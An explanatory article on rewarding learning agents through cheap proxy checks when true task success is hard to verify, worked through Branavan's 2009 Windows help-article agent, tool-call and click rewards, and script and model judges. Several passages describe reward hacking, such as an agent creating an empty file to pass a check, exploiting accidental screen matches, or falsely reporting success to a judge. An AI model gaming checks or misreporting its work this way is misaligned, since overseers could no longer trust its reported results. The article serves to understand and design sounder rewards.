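# Rewarding a learning agent through cheap checks when task success is hard to verify

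## What a reward does, and why true success is often hard to check

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and then scoring what it did. The score is the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In a board game, the rules determine who won, so a reward for winning is easy to compute. In many other tasks, success is harder to check. Someone who asks an agent to repair a computer fault, for example, may have no easy way to find out whether the fault is gone. A designer who wants to train that agent has to reward something else that software can check immediately and that tends to accompany a good repair. True success means that the agent actually did the task, which is difficult or impossible to observe during training. A proxy check is an easy-to-run automatic test whose result serves as the reward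 in place of true success.

### From reward to behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Branavan, Chen and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent that carries out the instructions in Windows help articles. Suppose the instructions are to open the Tools menu and click Internet Options. The state is the information available to the agent at a given moment: the windows and buttons on the screen, the text, and a record of which words it has already dealt with. An action is one command applied to one object, such as a left click on "Tools". The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each possible action a probability that depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task by the current policy. The reward is a number that scores what happened, and it can arrive after every action or only at the end.

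Training alternates between making attempts and adjusting the parameters. In the family of methods that most concerns designers of such agents, the policy-gradient methods, the adjustment has a simple shape, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives in essentially this form:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters and πθ(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The term with the ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make this action more likely in this state. A is a single number for how good the result was. The update moves the parameters in that direction if A is positive, so the agent will choose the action more often, and in the opposite direction if A is negative.

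That leaves the question of where A comes from. The raw reward would do, but it makes for erratic updates, so most methods subtract some notion of an average result and call the difference the advantage. Group-relative training, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, takes the average from the agent's own attempts. It samples a group of G attempts at the same task, scores each one, and computes for attempt i

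Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁ … r_G)

If one of four attempts at the menu task earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The rewarded attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58.

Suppose the policy chooses between only two first clicks, picks the right one with a probability of 20%, and only the winning attempt in the group began with it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives the update for a two-choice policy like this, whose only parameter is the log-odds of the choice. With a step size of 1, the group of four raises the probability of the right click from 20% to about 28%. Roughly four fifths of the update comes from the success, and the rest comes from the three failures, which make the wrong click less likely.

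Neither formula refers to the task, so the designer's intention affects the update only through r. If a check gives a reward of 1 to a failed attempt, the update strengthens that attempt's actions exactly as it would if the attempt had succeeded.

### Rewards that come only at the end

Even an accurate reward can be hard to learn from if it is sparse, meaning that the agent seldom receives it. In group-relative training, when every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. If an agent succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, every attempt in a group of eight will fail about two times in three. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) measured the effect on a set of programming exercises where partly correct attempts received the same zero reward as hopeless ones. It found that 83% of attempts earned no reward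 and 74% of groups gave no learning signal.

Long tasks make this worse. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on web-style research questions and on software repair, where one model averaged 83.7 turns per attempt. Plain group-relative training raised success rates by only 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points. On a fixed set of software tasks that the starting model had failed, the trained model solved 8.1%. The figure rose to 18.9% when a stronger model supplied short corrective stretches partway through failed attempts. This suggests that many of those failures were local and that the learner lacked a successful example more than ability. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, an agent with zero probability of success stays at zero because it has no successes to reinforce.

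A final reward also doesn't show which actions led to it. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that outcome-only group-relative training applies the same advantage to the whole attempt. A needless click in a successful attempt therefore becomes more probable along with the clicks that mattered, and correct early actions become less probable when the attempt later fails. These errors average out over enough attempts, but that can take a very large number of them when each attempt has dozens of steps.

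Designers often respond by adding extra reward for signs of progress, to guide learning towards the main goal. This practice is called reward shaping. Proxy checks can supply this extra reward as well as save money, because a check that can run after each instruction gives the agent a signal long before it first completes the whole task.

### Obstacles to checking the task itself

Rewarding an agent for completing a task requires a way to tell completion from failure. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that real desktops rarely provide an explicit, machine-readable signal of success, so many training pipelines rely on people to inspect the final state, which is expensive. Success is hard to check for different reasons in different tasks, and these reasons call for different remedies.

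The effect of an agent's actions is often hidden. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that had to switch an Ubuntu computer to "Do Not Disturb" and reported that it had done so. The screenshots of its attempt held no decisive evidence either way, but a second agent opened the system menu and found the setting still off. A judge can also mistake success for failure. In an example from *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent correctly updated a spreadsheet from the command line, but the window still displayed the old values, so a judge looking at the screen called the attempt a failure. Of the 321 desktop attempts collected in that paper, only 40 belong to tasks that an observer can typically assess from the visible interface. Success depends on hidden settings in another 89 and on the contents of a file in the remaining 192. Other effects are delayed.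 If the task was to stop a program from crashing once a week, it takes weeks to see whether the fix worked.

A task may also have many acceptable end states when the check accepts only one. The answers "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares text will reject one of them if the answer key contains the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checks used as rewards, reports an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, most often with a difference in language, formatting or notation. Mathematics is an easier case because a final answer at least has a definite value, whereas a program or a tidied folder can be right in far more ways than anyone will list in advance.

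Other tasks, such as marking the individual steps of a mathematical solution, can be judged only by experts, who are scarce and fallible. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset of such marks made carefully by well-trained annotators. A proof checker can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but as Gupta and Joshi note, it cannot certify that the statement expresses the intended problem. Someone who knows the mathematics still has to judge that.

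The last obstacle is the work needed to reset and inspect the system. Training needs a verdict on every rollout, so even a modest amount of work per verdict adds up quickly. Shi and colleagues compared two ways of judging desktop attempts with the same language model, GPT-5.5. Judging from the first and last screenshots took about 3,000 tokens (the units in which such models process text) and gave the right verdict 78.5% of the time. Letting the model open files and query settings raised accuracy to 86.9% but used 59,500 tokens on average, about twenty times as many. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriCUA* that inspection can also change the state being judged, because every probing click alters it. Repeating the agent's run may not restore that state, since the run depends partly on chance and may not reproduce unsaved edits or open dialogue boxes. They therefore allow their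 verifier one attempt per end state during training.

A patient person with access to the machine can usually determine whether each of a few hundred attempts truly succeeded. But a training run has many thousands of attempts, too many to check this way, so training relies on a proxy check instead.

### Counting a check's errors

A proxy check can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a failed attempt, or a wrong step, that the check accepts. A false negative is a successful attempt, or a right step, that it rejects. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and truly succeeds in 50 of them, and that an inspector later establishes which ones. Against a fairly loose check the count might come out like this:

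| | True successes (50) | True failures (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 40 | 285 (false positives) |
| Check rejects | 10 (false negatives) | 665 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true successes that the check accepts, here 40 out of 50, or 0.8. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts, here 285 out of 950, or 0.3. Their difference is Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, which is 0.5 in this case. A perfect check has a J of 1. A check that accepts successes and failures at the same rate has a J of 0 and provides no information about success, however often it accepts. A negative J means that the check accepts failures at a higher rate than successes, so it misleads on average.

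In the table's top row, the check gave 325 rewards, but only 40 of them, about 12%, went to real successes. The share is this low because success is rare, not because the check is especially bad. With nineteen failures for every success, even a moderate false positive rate produces far more false rewards than correct ones. If the agent succeeded half the time, the same TPR and FPR would produce 400 correct rewards and 150 false ones, so 73% of rewards would be deserved. At the start of training, reducing false positives therefore deserves more effort than catching missed successes. Catching every success, with a TPR of 1, would raise the share of deserved rewards only from 12% to 15%. To raise it to one half at the original TPR, the designer would have to cut the FPR from 0.3 to about 0.04.

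Published accuracy figures can hide how unreliable an evaluator's acceptances become when success is rare, because test collections tend to contain many successes. ZeroGUI, one of the screenshot-based evaluators that Shi and colleagues tested, accepted 95 of 171 successful attempts and 28 of 150 failed ones, so 77% of its acceptances were correct. If the same rates held for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, about 14% of its acceptances would be correct.

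An agent can still learn in the right direction when only a small share of its rewards are deserved. As long as the errors are random, the direction depends on J, the gap between a success's chance of earning the reward and a failure's. In the table these chances are 80% and 30%, so learning still favors success.

The proviso about randomness is important, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) focuses on it. A wrong verdict is a random error if its probability depends only on whether the attempt truly succeeded, and not on anything else the agent did. A systematic error recurs whenever the attempt has a certain feature, such as a keyword or a format, so the agent can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

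The table doesn't show whether the 285 false positives are scattered or all share one trait. If they share a trait that the agent can reproduce at will, training will tend to make that trait more common, and the false positive rate measured at the start will no longer hold. Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward without doing the intended task, whether or not the agent intends to. The agent in the example could do this just by leaving open a window full of labelled buttons, if the check only tests whether the next instruction mentions something on the screen.

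## A worked case: an agent that follows Windows help articles

The object-match check passes when at least one word of an instruction matches an object currently in the environment. It comes from a 2009 study in which Branavan and colleagues trained an agent to follow Windows help articles. The design is small enough to work through by hand, and the study also includes a puzzle game in which a program could check success exactly.

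### The task and the agent

Microsoft's support site published articles on tasks such as installing patches and changing security settings. Branavan and colleagues split 128 of them into 70 for training, 18 for development and 40 for testing. The average article had 4.4 sentences of about ten words each and required about ten actions. *Grounding Linguistic Analysis in Control Applications*, Branavan's doctoral thesis (2012), includes a similar article on making a service called Remote Registry start automatically. Its three sentences lead from the My Computer icon, through the Manage option and a list of services, to the setting. Following them takes eight commands.

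At each step the agent selects some words from the current sentence, a command and an object for the command to act on. The commands are left-click, right-click, double-click and type-into, plus a null command for words that describe no action. There are about 27 choices per step on average. The policy gives each one a probability based on 4,438 features, written φ(s, a), which record things like how closely a word resembles an object's label or whether the word "click" goes with a left-click:

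p(a | s) = exp(θ · φ(s, a)) / sum of exp(θ · φ(s, a′)) over all available actions a′

Each feature has a weight in θ, and training adjusts the weights after each attempt:

θ ← θ + r · Σₜ [φ(sₜ, aₜ) − average of φ(sₜ, a′) under the current policy]

This is the policy-gradient update with the raw reward r in place of the advantage. Suppose the agent paired "click" with a left-click when the policy gave all such pairings a combined probability of 30%. The term in brackets is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for that feature. A reward of 0.8 raises its weight by 0.56, and a reward of −1 lowers it by 0.7. All articles share the same weights, so the agent applies what it learns about "click" in one article to the rest.

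Windows 2000 ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can return to a saved state. Each reset took about 30 seconds and each command about one second, according to the documentation that Branavan, Zettlemoyer and Barzilay released with a follow-up paper, *Reading Between the Lines* (2010). At that speed, an average attempt takes 40 seconds, and one pass through the training articles takes about 47 minutes. To save time, they stored the system's responses and reused them whenever an agent repeated a sequence of commands, which worked because the same commands always had the same effect.

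The 2009 paper presents task completion as the natural reward. If an article explains how to delete a folder, a program can check whether the folder is gone. But Branavan and colleagues abandoned this reward for the Windows experiments, explaining only that verifying completion is "a challenging system issue in its own right". The difficulty is probably that the articles have different goals, so someone would have to find out where Windows stores the result of each one and write a test for it. That could easily take as long as writing down the correct clicks, which is the work the researchers wanted to avoid.

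### The reward

Branavan describes the substitute as an imitation of how an ordinary reader notices a mistake, when the next instruction mentions something that isn't on the screen. As the agent reaches each sentence, a program compares its words with the labels of the objects on the screen. A word matches a label if the edit distance between them (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other) is below a threshold.

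If no word of a sentence matches, the 2009 paper assumes the agent misread an earlier sentence, and the whole attempt gets a reward of −1. Otherwise the reward is positive, rising linearly with the percentage of words the agent assigned to real commands and falling linearly with the number of actions.

The thesis turns this description into a formula. Let sentence i have nᵢ words, of which the agent assigned wᵢ to commands, and let cᵢ be the number of commands it carried out. The score for sentence i is

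(wᵢ / nᵢ) × (1 − cᵢ / nᵢ) if sentence i + 1 has a match, and −1 if it doesn't.

The reward is the sum of these scores over every sentence except the last. Suppose an article has four sentences, and each one with a matching successor scores 0.8. An attempt with one mismatch gets −1 under the 2009 wording, but 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 under the formula, which is still well below the 2.4 for an attempt with no mismatch. The formula also does not score the agent's actions in the last sentence.

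The matching requirement encourages the agent to reach a screen where it can follow the next instruction. But one matching word is enough, even if it isn't the word the instruction is about. The last instruction in the Remote Registry article is to start the service, and the Windows taskbar has a button labelled Start. If the program counts that button as a present object, the last instruction will match on almost any screen, even if the agent never opened the list of services.

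The share of words assigned to commands encourages the agent to interpret the whole sentence. Without it, the agent could assign most words to the null command and ignore any step that the next sentence doesn't depend on. But the formula counts words without checking whether they describe the command. An agent that assigns all ten words of a sentence to a single click scores 1 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.9, whatever it clicked.

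The deduction for commands discourages needless clicking, including clicks whose only use is to bring more labels onto the screen, but it also discourages necessary clicks. If a ten-word sentence describes three commands, the agent scores 0.7 for carrying out all three and 0.9 for carrying out only one. The risk of a −1 deters it from skipping the other two. If the complete sequence always leads to a match, skipping gives a higher average reward only when the next sentence would still match at least 89% of the time. Ordinary accidental matches are probably rarer than that, but a button that is always on the screen could match more often.

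### The check's errors, worked by hand

The 2009 paper acknowledges that accidental matches will let some wrong attempts through, but it doesn't report how often. The rates here are invented to illustrate how the errors combine. Suppose that after a mistake the agent stays in a wrong state, and that each later sentence matches something there by accident 40% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a mistake escapes in a four-sentence article then depends on where it happens:

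| Sentence with the first mistake | Later sentences that could reveal it | Chance that it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.4³ = 0.064 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

A mistake the agent makes on the last sentence always goes undetected because no later sentence can reveal it. This matters because the last sentence often contains the step that achieves the article's goal. In the Remote Registry article, the first two sentences only open the right windows, and the third changes the setting. The agent may still learn to handle final steps from other articles in which similar steps come earlier, because it uses the same weights for all of them.

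Suppose a sentence fails to match in a correct state 5% of the time, perhaps because the article and the screen use different words. All four sentences of a correctly executed article then match with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the check penalises a correct attempt 18.5% of the time. Under the thesis's formula, only three sentences need to match, so the figure falls to 14.3%.

From these numbers, the check's true positive rate is 0.815. If a failed attempt is equally likely to make its first mistake in any of the four sentences, the false positive rate is about 0.34. Such an attempt earns a reward only if there is a match for every sentence up to and including the one with the mistake, at 95% each, and the failure then goes undetected in any later sentences. Youden's index is therefore about 0.47. For mistakes in the last sentence alone, the index is zero because those attempts pass as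 often as correct ones.

Longer articles make early mistakes easier to detect but cause more correct attempts to be penalised. With eight sentences, a mistake in the second goes undetected only 0.4% of the time, but 34% of correct attempts get a −1. The assumption that matches are independent is also optimistic. If whatever accidentally matches the third sentence stays on screen and also matches the fourth, a mistake in the second of four sentences goes undetected 40% of the time instead of 16%.

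When a sentence fails to match after a correct attempt, how much harm this does depends on what happens after a wrong attempt. Some sentences can't match on any screen. For example, an article might end by saying that the procedure is complete, or it might mention a control that the agent's software can't detect. According to the documentation from Branavan and colleagues, the software could observe only objects from the standard Windows 2000 interface library. Under the 2009 rule, every attempt at an article containing such a sentence gets −1, correct or not.

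That costs less than it seems to. Take again a policy that chooses only between a correct and a wrong action. If p is the probability of the correct action, the average change in its log-odds per attempt, with a step size of 1, is

p(1 − p) × (reward for the correct action − reward for the wrong action)

If both rewards are −1, the difference is zero and the policy doesn't drift either way on average. Each −1 makes the action the agent tried less likely. The agent tries the more likely action more often, but each penalty for it moves the log-odds by a smaller amount, so the effects cancel over many attempts. The designer loses a training article, and the updates add some noise.

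A sentence that matches only in a wrong state does much more harm. For example, an article might tell the reader to click OK in the Folder Options window and then say that the folder options are now saved. Clicking OK closes the window, so nothing matches the final sentence and the correct attempt gets −1. If the agent never clicks OK, the window stays open and its title matches. If that wrong attempt earns 0.8, the difference in the formula is −1.8, and at p = 0.5 the log-odds of clicking OK fall by 0.45 per attempt on average. Because the weights are shared, the agent also becomes less likely to click OK in other articles. A designer who finds correct attempts failing the check should run some wrong attempts at the same articles to see whether they pass.

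### What the agent learned

Branavan and colleagues scored the trained agents on the 40 test articles against human-written action sequences. An action counted as correct if it had the right command and parameters, and an article counted as correct only if every action in it was correct. For comparison, they trained agents on human annotations, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the written sequence and 0 for anything else. They also ran two simple rules that acted on the first object named in each sentence, one choosing a command at random and the other always left-clicking.

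| Method | Actions correct | Sentences correct | Articles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random command | 12.8% | 10.1% | 0% |
| Always left-click | 28.7% | 19.7% | 10.0% |
| Object-match reward only | 64.7% | 59.0% | 37.5% |
| 20 of 70 articles annotated, object-match reward on the rest | 72.3% | 70.2% | 47.5% |
| All 70 articles annotated | 75.6% | 71.4% | 52.5% |

Training with the object-match reward gave more than twice the accuracy of the better rule, so the reward clearly carried useful information despite its errors. Annotating 20 articles closed about 70% of the remaining gap in action accuracy. For every number of annotated articles that Branavan and colleagues tried, adding the unannotated articles with the object-match reward improved performance.

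The differences in whole-article success are less certain. The last three rows of the table correspond to 15, 19 and 21 correct articles out of 40 in the test set. The paper reports a statistically significant gain in correct actions at each of those steps, but not in correct articles.

The annotations may have corrected how the agent linked words to commands. In articles that the agent completed correctly, Branavan and colleagues found that it had linked 81.9% of words to the right command with the object-match reward alone, and 98.9% with 20 annotated articles. The object-match reward is given for assigning words to commands, whether or not the assignment is right, so inaccurate links are to be expected. They may do little harm while the clicks are right, but the agent relies on its links when it meets new text.

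### What the gap to annotation leaves open

The gap of 10.9 percentage points between the object-match reward and full annotation comes partly from the check's errors and partly from other differences between the two methods. Branavan and colleagues show that training on the annotation reward is equivalent to ordinary supervised learning, which directly raises the probability of the annotated sequence. An annotation therefore gives the agent the correct action at every step, whereas even a perfect completion check would only confirm success after the agent had found a working sequence itself.

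The scoring may also favour agents trained on annotations. The test compares the agent's actions with one written sequence, so an agent that reached the same setting through a different menu would lose marks. Training on annotations teaches the agent to follow the annotators' routes, while the object-match reward does not favour those routes over others.

The puzzle game, Crossblock, shows that an exact check can also be incomplete. The player clears squares from a grid by drawing lines, each of which must cross a set number of squares. A program can easily check whether the grid is clear, so Branavan and colleagues based the reward on completion. They gave −1 to an attempt that ended where the puzzle could no longer be solved, and they gave a solved puzzle a positive reward proportional to the share of tutorial words assigned to commands.

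They used 50 puzzles with written tutorials, training on 40 and testing on 10, and averaged the results over five such splits. The agent got 45.3% of the test puzzles right with the completion reward, 52.3% with 10 of the 40 training tutorials annotated, and 63.0% with all 40 annotated. The 17.7-point gap between the completion reward and full annotation is slightly larger than the 15-point gap for whole Windows articles, even though the completion reward involved no accidental matches. This shows that training on annotations can produce much better results than training on a reward that judges completion correctly. It doesn't show that the object-match check's errors were harmless, because the two tasks are too different.

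The puzzle agent could also pass an exact check on the outcome without understanding the text. A version that couldn't see the tutorials' words still solved 34% of the puzzles, because every puzzle has the same goal, an empty grid. The Windows agent had no such shortcut, because only the article specified its task.

To measure how much the check's errors hurt learning, Branavan and colleagues would have needed another Windows run with the same articles and learning method, but with rewards for actually completing the task. They couldn't do this because they had no completion test for Windows.

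### The 2010 follow-up

The 2009 agent could follow only instructions that stated each command. In 2010 Branavan and colleagues addressed instructions that omit steps, such as "open control panel", which requires clicking Start, then Settings, then Control Panel. They kept the original training articles and added 60 test articles, each containing at least one such instruction. On average, each of these instructions required about three commands.

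During training, the new agent recorded which screens its commands led to. When choosing an action, it could consider the best reward it might reach, how many steps that would take, and the average reward it had received at a given screen. All of these estimates come from the proxy check, so a screen that often produced accidental matches would have looked promising, giving the check's errors a second way to influence the agent.

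The reward also became simpler. An attempt now received a positive reward only if every sentence had at least one command whose words matched the label of the object it acted on, and a negative reward otherwise. This closes some of the earlier loopholes, because a matching label somewhere on the screen is no longer enough and the last sentence needs a matching command too. But the agent can still pass the check by clicking any object named in the sentence, even if that is the wrong action, and the reward no longer penalises extra commands. Branavan and colleagues report that the new reward performed about as well as the 2009 version.

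The new agent interpreted 61.5% of the high-level instructions correctly, against 2.2% for the 2009 agent. The record of screens had to come from relevant exploration. In the slides for their talk, Branavan and colleagues report an accuracy of only 28% with a record of the same size made from random commands. Full annotation lowered the score on high-level instructions to 49.2%. They attribute this to the agent exploring less and so learning less about the system.

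On the original 40 test articles, the new agent got 79.3% of actions right without any annotations, compared with 75.6% for the 2009 agent with all 70 training articles annotated. Annotating every training article didn't change the new agent's figure. The new agent did better even though its check was still loose, so at least part of the 2009 agent's shortfall came from limits on what it could take into account when choosing an action. Annotation did raise the reported share of whole articles the new agent got right, from 51.7% to 65.0%. But 51.7% isn't a possible fraction of 40 articles, so it may be an average over several runs or an error.

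## Choosing what the environment can report

Designers can usually observe more than the on-screen labels that Branavan and colleagues used for their reward. The table lists six kinds of check, roughly from least to most resource-intensive. The example task is to rename the file draft.txt in the Reports folder to final.txt.

| What the check observes | When the verdict arrives | A typical false positive | A typical false negative |
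|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object named in the instruction is present | At each instruction | The agent has opened another folder that also contains a draft.txt | The folder view shortens the name to "dra…" |
| Whether the command is valid and runs without error | After each command | The agent renames the wrong file | The right command triggers a harmless warning that counts as an error |
| Whether the state changed | After each command | The agent deletes the file | The check compares screenshots, and the folder window is minimised |
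| Whether the agent reached a landmark or subgoal, such as opening the Reports folder | Partway through | The agent opens the folder and stops | The agent renames the file from the command line without opening the folder |
| Whether the final state passes a test, such as final.txt being in Reports | At the end | The agent creates an empty file called final.txt | The test uses a fixed path, but Reports is on another drive |
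| Whether a learned model judges the attempt successful | Usually at the end | The agent falsely reports success, and the model accepts the report | The window still shows the old name |

Which check takes the least work and computing power depends on the number of tasks. One program can look for objects, errors or changes in every task, but landmarks and final states usually need a new test for each one. A model judge needs only the task description, but it uses computing power on every attempt, and the designer needs hand-labelled attempts to find out how often it is wrong. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 4,000 tasks for a desktop agent and trained the agent on 725 of them. It used a model judge because writing and debugging a script for each task would have taken too much work. For twenty tasks, scripts might well take less work than a model judge.

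### Necessary, sufficient and correlated conditions

A necessary condition holds in every successful attempt, so a check for one rejects only failures and has a TPR of 1. It may still accept many failures. For example, an agent that renames a file from the command line must issue a command that the computer can run, but an agent that renames the wrong file also issues such a command.

A sufficient condition holds only in successful attempts, so checking for one gives a false positive rate of 0 but may miss many successes. Suppose someone has recorded a sequence of commands that renames the file. An attempt that repeats the sequence from the same starting state will succeed, but a check for that sequence would miss attempts that rename the file with other commands.

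Many checks observe something that is only correlated with success, so they make both kinds of error. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) tested one such check by rewarding longer reasoning when they trained language models to use tools, which are outside programs such as search engines. Longer reasoning may accompany careful work, but it doesn't guarantee the right call. With the added reward, accuracy on a test of tool use fell from 46.2% to 33.2% for their smallest model and from 53.0% to 48.9% for a larger one, while a third model gained about a point. The smallest model's accuracy at recognising when none of the available tools was relevant also fell, from 56.4% to 4.5%.

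Two checks can have the same Youden's index and still give the agent very different rewards. A necessary condition with an FPR of 0.5 and a sufficient condition with a TPR of 0.5 both have a J of 0.5. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the necessary condition gives 525 rewards, 475 of them to failures, while the sufficient condition gives 25, all to successes. Under the sufficient condition, about 82% of groups of eight attempts will contain no rewards. An agent that already succeeds fairly often can still learn from this stricter check, but one that almost never succeeds may learn nothing from it.

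### Why necessary conditions fail once coded

If an instruction tells the agent to click a button, a program checking that the button is present can only test something more specific, such as whether a label on the screen resembles a word in the instruction. The instruction might say "trash" when the screen says "Recycle Bin". A software update might rename "Preferences" to "Settings", and every correct attempt at that step would then fail the check. The designer can add synonyms or accept looser matches, but this also gives failed attempts more ways to pass.

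Errors caused by alternative routes are harder to fix. If 20% of successful attempts use the command line and the check requires a particular window, its TPR can't exceed 0.8, however carefully the designer handles the labels. These errors are systematic, so the agent will learn to avoid the command line. That does little harm if the window is always available, but some tasks may be possible only from the command line.

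Even the requirement that something must change has exceptions. Yang and colleagues note that 30 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a widely used collection of desktop tasks, are impossible by design. The agent should declare these tasks infeasible, but a check that requires a state change would reject that response.

A coded check intended as a sufficient condition for success can also pass when the task hasn't been done. For example, if the check for renaming a file is that final.txt exists in the Reports folder, an agent can pass it by creating an empty file with that name. Comparing the file's contents with the original would catch this, but the designer has to anticipate the problem.

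### Rewards for tool calls

The easiest way to check a tool call is to test whether the tool exists and whether the parameters have the required names and types. The call can't run otherwise, and the test needs no annotated examples. But a valid call can still be useless, so several recent methods compare the agent's call with a reference call known to suit the request.

Checks on tool calls vary in strictness. *SpaceTools* (2025) includes a comparison method that gives a reward of 1 only if the format, the tool's name and all its arguments exactly match the reference. *MATCH* (2026) describes two other approaches. ToolRL gives partial credit for each part of the call, while Tool-Zero changes how strictly it scores the parts as training proceeds.

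Qian and colleagues calculate the ToolRL reward in two parts. The agent earns 1 point for putting the required fields in the right order, and a correctness score of

6 × (name score + parameter score + value score) / (highest possible total) − 3

When there is one reference call, choosing the right tool is enough for a name score of 1. The parameter score is the number of parameter names that the agent's call shares with the reference call, divided by the number of distinct names across the two calls. The value score is the number of parameters with the right value. The full reward ranges from −3 to 4.

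Suppose the user asks for the temperature in Paris in Celsius, and the reference call uses a weather tool with the city "Paris" and the unit "C". An agent that calls the same tool with "London" instead gets 3 of 4 possible points, one each for the tool name, the parameter names and the unit. Its correctness score is 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5, and the format point raises its reward to 2.5 out of 4, although its answer will be about the wrong city. An agent that gets the right temperature from a different weather tool with different parameter names scores −3 for correctness and −2 overall.

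Group-relative training limits the harm from this partial credit. If the other three calls in the group score −2, the London call is above average and becomes more likely. Once the other calls are for Paris and score 4, the London call is below average and becomes less likely. The reward for using the wrong tool is harder to justify, because it penalises a correct answer at every stage of training.

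Qian and colleagues report that training with this reward still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on their main test from 42.0% to 58.4%. Supervised training on the same 4,000 examples lowered it to 36.5%. Both methods used reference calls, so the comparison shows the value of this reward when annotations exist, but not how well a validity check alone would work.

### Rewards for clicks

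Agents that operate a screen must turn an instruction such as "open the settings" into a position to click. The usual reward depends on a box drawn around the right element. If the box runs from x₁ to x₂ horizontally and from y₁ to y₂ vertically, *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) gives a point-in-box reward of

1 if x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂, and 0 otherwise,

where (x, y) is the predicted click. It also rewards the agent for writing the click as a valid command. *GUI-C²* (2026) uses a weighted sum of rewards for the format, the click and the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes. It keeps the weight on format low because a well-formed command is necessary but says little about where the click lands.

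The box rule is almost exact for checking whether the agent hit a given element. As a test of task success, it produces a false negative if a second button does the same job, and a false positive if the agent clicks "Submit" before filling in the form. It also requires a correct box for every training example, which is more information than the object-match check requires.

*GuirlVG* (2025) compared several click rewards using the same model and 500 training steps. Rewarding any click within 80 pixels of the element's centre gave 82.7% accuracy. Rewarding the overlap between boxes gave 81.6%, or 79.9% when the reward was all-or-nothing with a threshold of one half. Rewarding any click inside the element's box did best, which makes sense because the 80-pixel rule can accept a click beside a small button and reject one near the end of a wide button.

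*GUI-G²* (2025) uses a reward that falls off smoothly, so the agent can still learn from near misses when every click in a group misses. *UI-AGILE* (2025) also replaces the yes-or-no reward with one based on distance from the centre, scaled to the size of the box so that small and large buttons are treated comparably. Both methods give more frequent feedback by rewarding some failures. The results from *GuirlVG* don't show whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, because its only graded reward measured the overlap of boxes.

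### Landmarks and subgoals

Landmark checks predate today's language-model agents. Misra, Bennett and colleagues trained an agent to follow directions across a simulated field 50 units wide (*Mapping Instructions to Actions in 3D Environments with Visual Goal Prediction*, 2018). An attempt counted as complete if the agent stopped within 5 units of the goal. An agent that stopped immediately passed 8.2% of the development tasks, presumably because it started close enough to the goal.

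The check also rejected reasonable attempts. Human followers passed only 63% of 100 sampled tasks. But raters gave human paths on 50 sampled tasks an average score of 4.38 out of 5, which suggests that many of the rejected paths were sensible readings of vague directions. The final position also can't show which route the agent took. Of 200 instructions that Misra and colleagues examined, 94 constrained the route, for example by telling the agent to pass an object on a particular side.

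Subgoals are useful when circumstances outside the agent's control prevent success. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives each web attempt separate scores for process and outcome. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page before it can add it to the cart gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. The process score credits good steps that the outcome score misses, but it becomes a false positive if the designer treats it as evidence that the user got the product.

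### How often scripts and model judges are wrong

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared scripts and model judges with expert opinion on web tasks. Six experts labelled 1,302 attempts by agents built on four language models. A second annotator also labelled a subset of these attempts, and the two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

The benchmarks' own scripts accepted 55.9% of the successful attempts, and 83.8% of their acceptances were correct. The most precise model judge, based on GPT-4o, accepted 83.1% of the successes, but only 69.8% of its acceptances were correct. A judge that used written summaries of the changes between screens accepted 82.4% of the successes, and 52.5% of its acceptances were correct. For every 100 successes in the collection, the scripts accepted 56 successes and 11 failures, the GPT-4o judge accepted 83 and 36, and the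 judge that used summaries accepted 82 and 75.

The individual mistakes are easy to understand. One task asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, and a script rejected a full-sentence answer naming Acadia National Park because the script accepted only the name. Another task was to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but a model judge recorded a purchase.

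These errors can change which agent looks better. On the WebArena tasks, the experts judged GPT-4o successful 42.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, but the scripts rated Qwen2.5-VL higher, at 29.5% against 25.6%.

For desktop tasks, passing a script's checks can come close to a sufficient condition for success. In a manual audit of every attempt accepted by the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, *Agentic Reward Modeling* found no false positives. Two annotators found 37 and 35 false negatives, agreeing on 34. In one, the agent had used shell commands instead of the graphical interface. In another, it had added a spreadsheet column at position D when the script checked only column C. The audit covers only the attempts these agents made, so an agent trained against the same scripts might still find a way to pass without succeeding.

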